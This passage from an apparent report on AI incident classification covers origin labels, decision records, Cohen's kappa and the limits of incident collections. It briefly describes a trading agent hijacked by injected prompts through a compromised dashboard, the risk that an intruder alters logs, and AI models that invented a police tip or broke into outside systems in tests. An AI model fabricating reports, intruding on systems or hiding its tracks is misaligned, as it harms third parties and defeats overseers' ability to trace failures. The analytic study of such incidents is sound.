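The trigger was malicious and came from the operating environment, since the attacker was an outsider. Another analyst might choose system use because the attacker gave instructions through the owner's controls, but counting the attacker as a user would hide the break-in.

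The weakness is much harder to classify, because the answer depends on how the attacker reached the dashboard:

- If the dashboard had a security flaw, the origin is software design.
- If the owner chose a weak password or exposed it, the origin is system use.
- If the agent had rules against such transfers and the prompts got around them, software design contributed in a second way.
- If the owner let the agent make large transfers without approval, system use contributed.

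Several of these could be true at once. Without evidence about the break-in, the accurate entry is "unknown", even though a guess would make the data look more complete.

The theft shows how arbitrary severity grades can be near a boundary. Under MIL-STD-882E, a loss of $106,200 is graded marginal, because that category starts at $100,000. If the price of ETH had been 6% lower, the same theft would have been graded negligible. Analysts should therefore record the amount as well as the grade, and note that such transfers are usually irreversible.

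Wang and colleagues treat the agent as highly autonomous, which seems right because it acted on stored instructions that nobody was reviewing. The incident's single label is "operating environment", unless the designers claimed the agent could withstand this kind of attack.

### Which records make an origin traceable?

Wojton and Porter divide the decisions behind a system's behaviour into perception (how it interprets its situation), goals (what it aims to achieve, and within what limits) and choice of procedure (what it does next). If a system records these separately, an investigator can look for the first one that went wrong. The table applies this division to the three incidents.

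| Decision | Uber crash | False tip | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The woman's changing classification and predicted path | The text of the police page | The attacker's prompts |
| Goal | Follow the route without unnecessary hard braking | Invent and perform a task, within a list of prohibitions | Carry out the queued instructions |
| Choice of procedure | Steer around her, then pause, then slow gradually | Write and submit a tip | Transfer the money |
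| Question the records may not answer | How far Uber's practices caused the operator's inattention | Why the model invented a witness | Who reached the dashboard, and how |

Uber's records are the most useful of the three. An outside observer can't tell whether a car failed to brake because its sensor failed, its software misread the scene or its planner delayed braking. The data showed no sensor failure and separated two design faults, the misclassification and the pause. Engineers could have corrected the misclassification without removing the pause.

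For the false tip, a record of the page was enough to show that the model had invented the description rather than misread one. Explaining why it did so is harder, because a single language model reads the page, interprets the task and chooses the action, without producing a separate output for each step that an investigator could compare. Wojton and Porter warn that working out what drives decisions takes large amounts of data when a system is built as one learned network, and they find it easier when the system consists of separate modules.

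Decision records can also fail to show an attack. The trading agent's log might show an instruction arriving through the dashboard followed by a transfer, just as it would if the owner had asked for one. Without also knowing who logged in, from where, and whether anybody had changed the settings, an investigator could mistake an attack for the owner's error.

Wojton and Porter suggest that such recording could also help detect attacks as they happen, but one of their slides marks the data infrastructure as an opportunity for adversaries. An intruder who can alter the log can hide the origin of a failure, so the system should store copies where neither the agent nor its ordinary operators can change them.

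### Measuring agreement

Two analysts who chose labels at random would still agree on some cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the invented results below, two analysts labelled the same 100 incidents, each giving every incident one label.

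| First analyst's label | Second: software design | Second: operating environment | Second: system use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 38 | 7 | 5 | 50 |
| Operating environment | 7 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| System use | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 38 + 20 + 12 = 70 cases, so the observed agreement is 0.70. If each analyst had used the labels equally often but at random, both would have chosen software design in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Adding the other two labels gives the chance agreement:

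0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

kappa = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

The analysts achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A common convention calls this "moderate". It is also only an estimate, and with 100 cases its standard error is roughly:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.07

The 95% range therefore runs from about 0.37 to 0.66, and a study of 100 incidents can show little more than that the analysts agree more often than chance would predict.

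The same 70% agreement would be much less impressive if one label dominated. If both analysts put 80 cases under software design and 10 under each of the other labels, chance agreement would be 0.66 and kappa only about 0.12. Such a skew could easily arise if analysts labelled every case by the origin of its weakness, because many weaknesses come from development.

Kappa measures how consistently analysts label incidents, not whether their labels are correct. If analysts had to label every crash by the official probable cause, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would all leave the software out of the Uber case. The overall kappa also doesn't show which categories analysts disagree about. In the table, 14 of the 30 disagreements are between software design and operating environment, so clarifying that boundary would improve agreement most.

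### Published agreement figures

Studies of failures in AI agents mostly report high agreement. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which classifies failures in teams of language-model agents, reports a kappa of 0.88. The table lists this figure alongside those from two studies described earlier.

| Study | What people labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Failures in records of agents' work | 0.88 |
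| Wang and colleagues | Whether a candidate incident belonged in the study | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | Failure modes | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | Low or high autonomy | 0.95 |
| Shah and colleagues | Which software projects to include, first attempt | 0.32 |
| Shah and colleagues | The same, after refining the criteria | 0.83 |
| Shah and colleagues | The type of each project | 0.86 |

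The most informative result may be that agreement between the two annotators in Shah and colleagues' study rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after they settled their disagreements and wrote clearer criteria. They were only deciding whether a project was an AI agent project, yet at first they agreed little more than chance would predict. People who apply a taxonomy without such discussion may agree no more than these annotators did initially.

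The high agreement figures come from favourable conditions. In Wang and colleagues' study, the two people who measured agreement had also developed the categories. Their task was also easier than choosing a single origin, because they could give an incident every failure mode that the evidence supported. After the agreement test, they divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most incidents have labels from only one person.

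Shah and colleagues report kappas for choosing and sorting projects, but not for labelling the 385 fault reports. The researchers settled disagreements over those labels as they went, which probably improved the labels but doesn't show whether two people working separately would have reached the same ones.

Some papers report only percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 matched human judgement in 85% of 68 checks on whether an item described a real bug. If the model and the people each called two thirds of the items bugs, they would agree about 56% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.67. That is still fairly good agreement, but weaker than the 85% figure suggests.

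These figures don't cover the labels that caused trouble in Tempe and Philadelphia. It is usually easy to tell a low-autonomy chatbot from an agent that works alone, but deciding whether a company acted as designer or user involves a judgement about responsibility. People with a stake in the answer may disagree even when the criteria are clear.

### Why incident collections can't give rates

To calculate a failure rate, an analyst needs the number of failures and the amount of use. Incident collections include only some failures and usually lack data on use. They also over-represent severe failures, because journalists, regulators and courts pay more attention to those. The next table uses invented numbers to show how large this bias can be.

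| Severity | Failures that happen | Share that becomes public | Failures in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In this example, severe failures are 1% of all failures but 83% of the collection. If autonomous systems attracted more press attention than other systems, the same bias could make autonomy look dangerous even if it had no effect.

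Uber's internal records give an idea of the incidents that don't become well known. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car, in two the test car hit something, and in two a pedestrian vandalised the test car. Even these counts need interpretation, because 25 of the 33 were rear-end crashes, which look like other drivers' mistakes, but some could have happened because the test car braked unexpectedly.

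Adding a measure of use, such as miles driven, doesn't always help. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route in Tempe about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, with one death. Using those figures as a death rate for the company's cars would be misleading, since the route is of interest only because somebody died there. Uber also tested on four other routes in the area and in several other cities.

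Failures caught privately often leave no public record, and some go unnoticed even by the company that holds the logs. The Philadelphia tip sat in both Anthropic's logs and the police website's records for more than two months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar gap. The company searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found the three incidents it disclosed in July, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January.

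Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate either, because a model could break into an outside system only in tests with internet access, and most of the transcripts showed no sign of it.

The overlap between collections gives a rough idea of how much they miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public collections. One had 20, the other had 16, and only six were in both, so together they held 30. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping:

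estimated total = 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

On this estimate, the two collections together miss more than 40% of such incidents. The true share is probably higher. The method assumes that incidents enter each collection independently, but both collections rely on press reports, so they tend to include the same ones.
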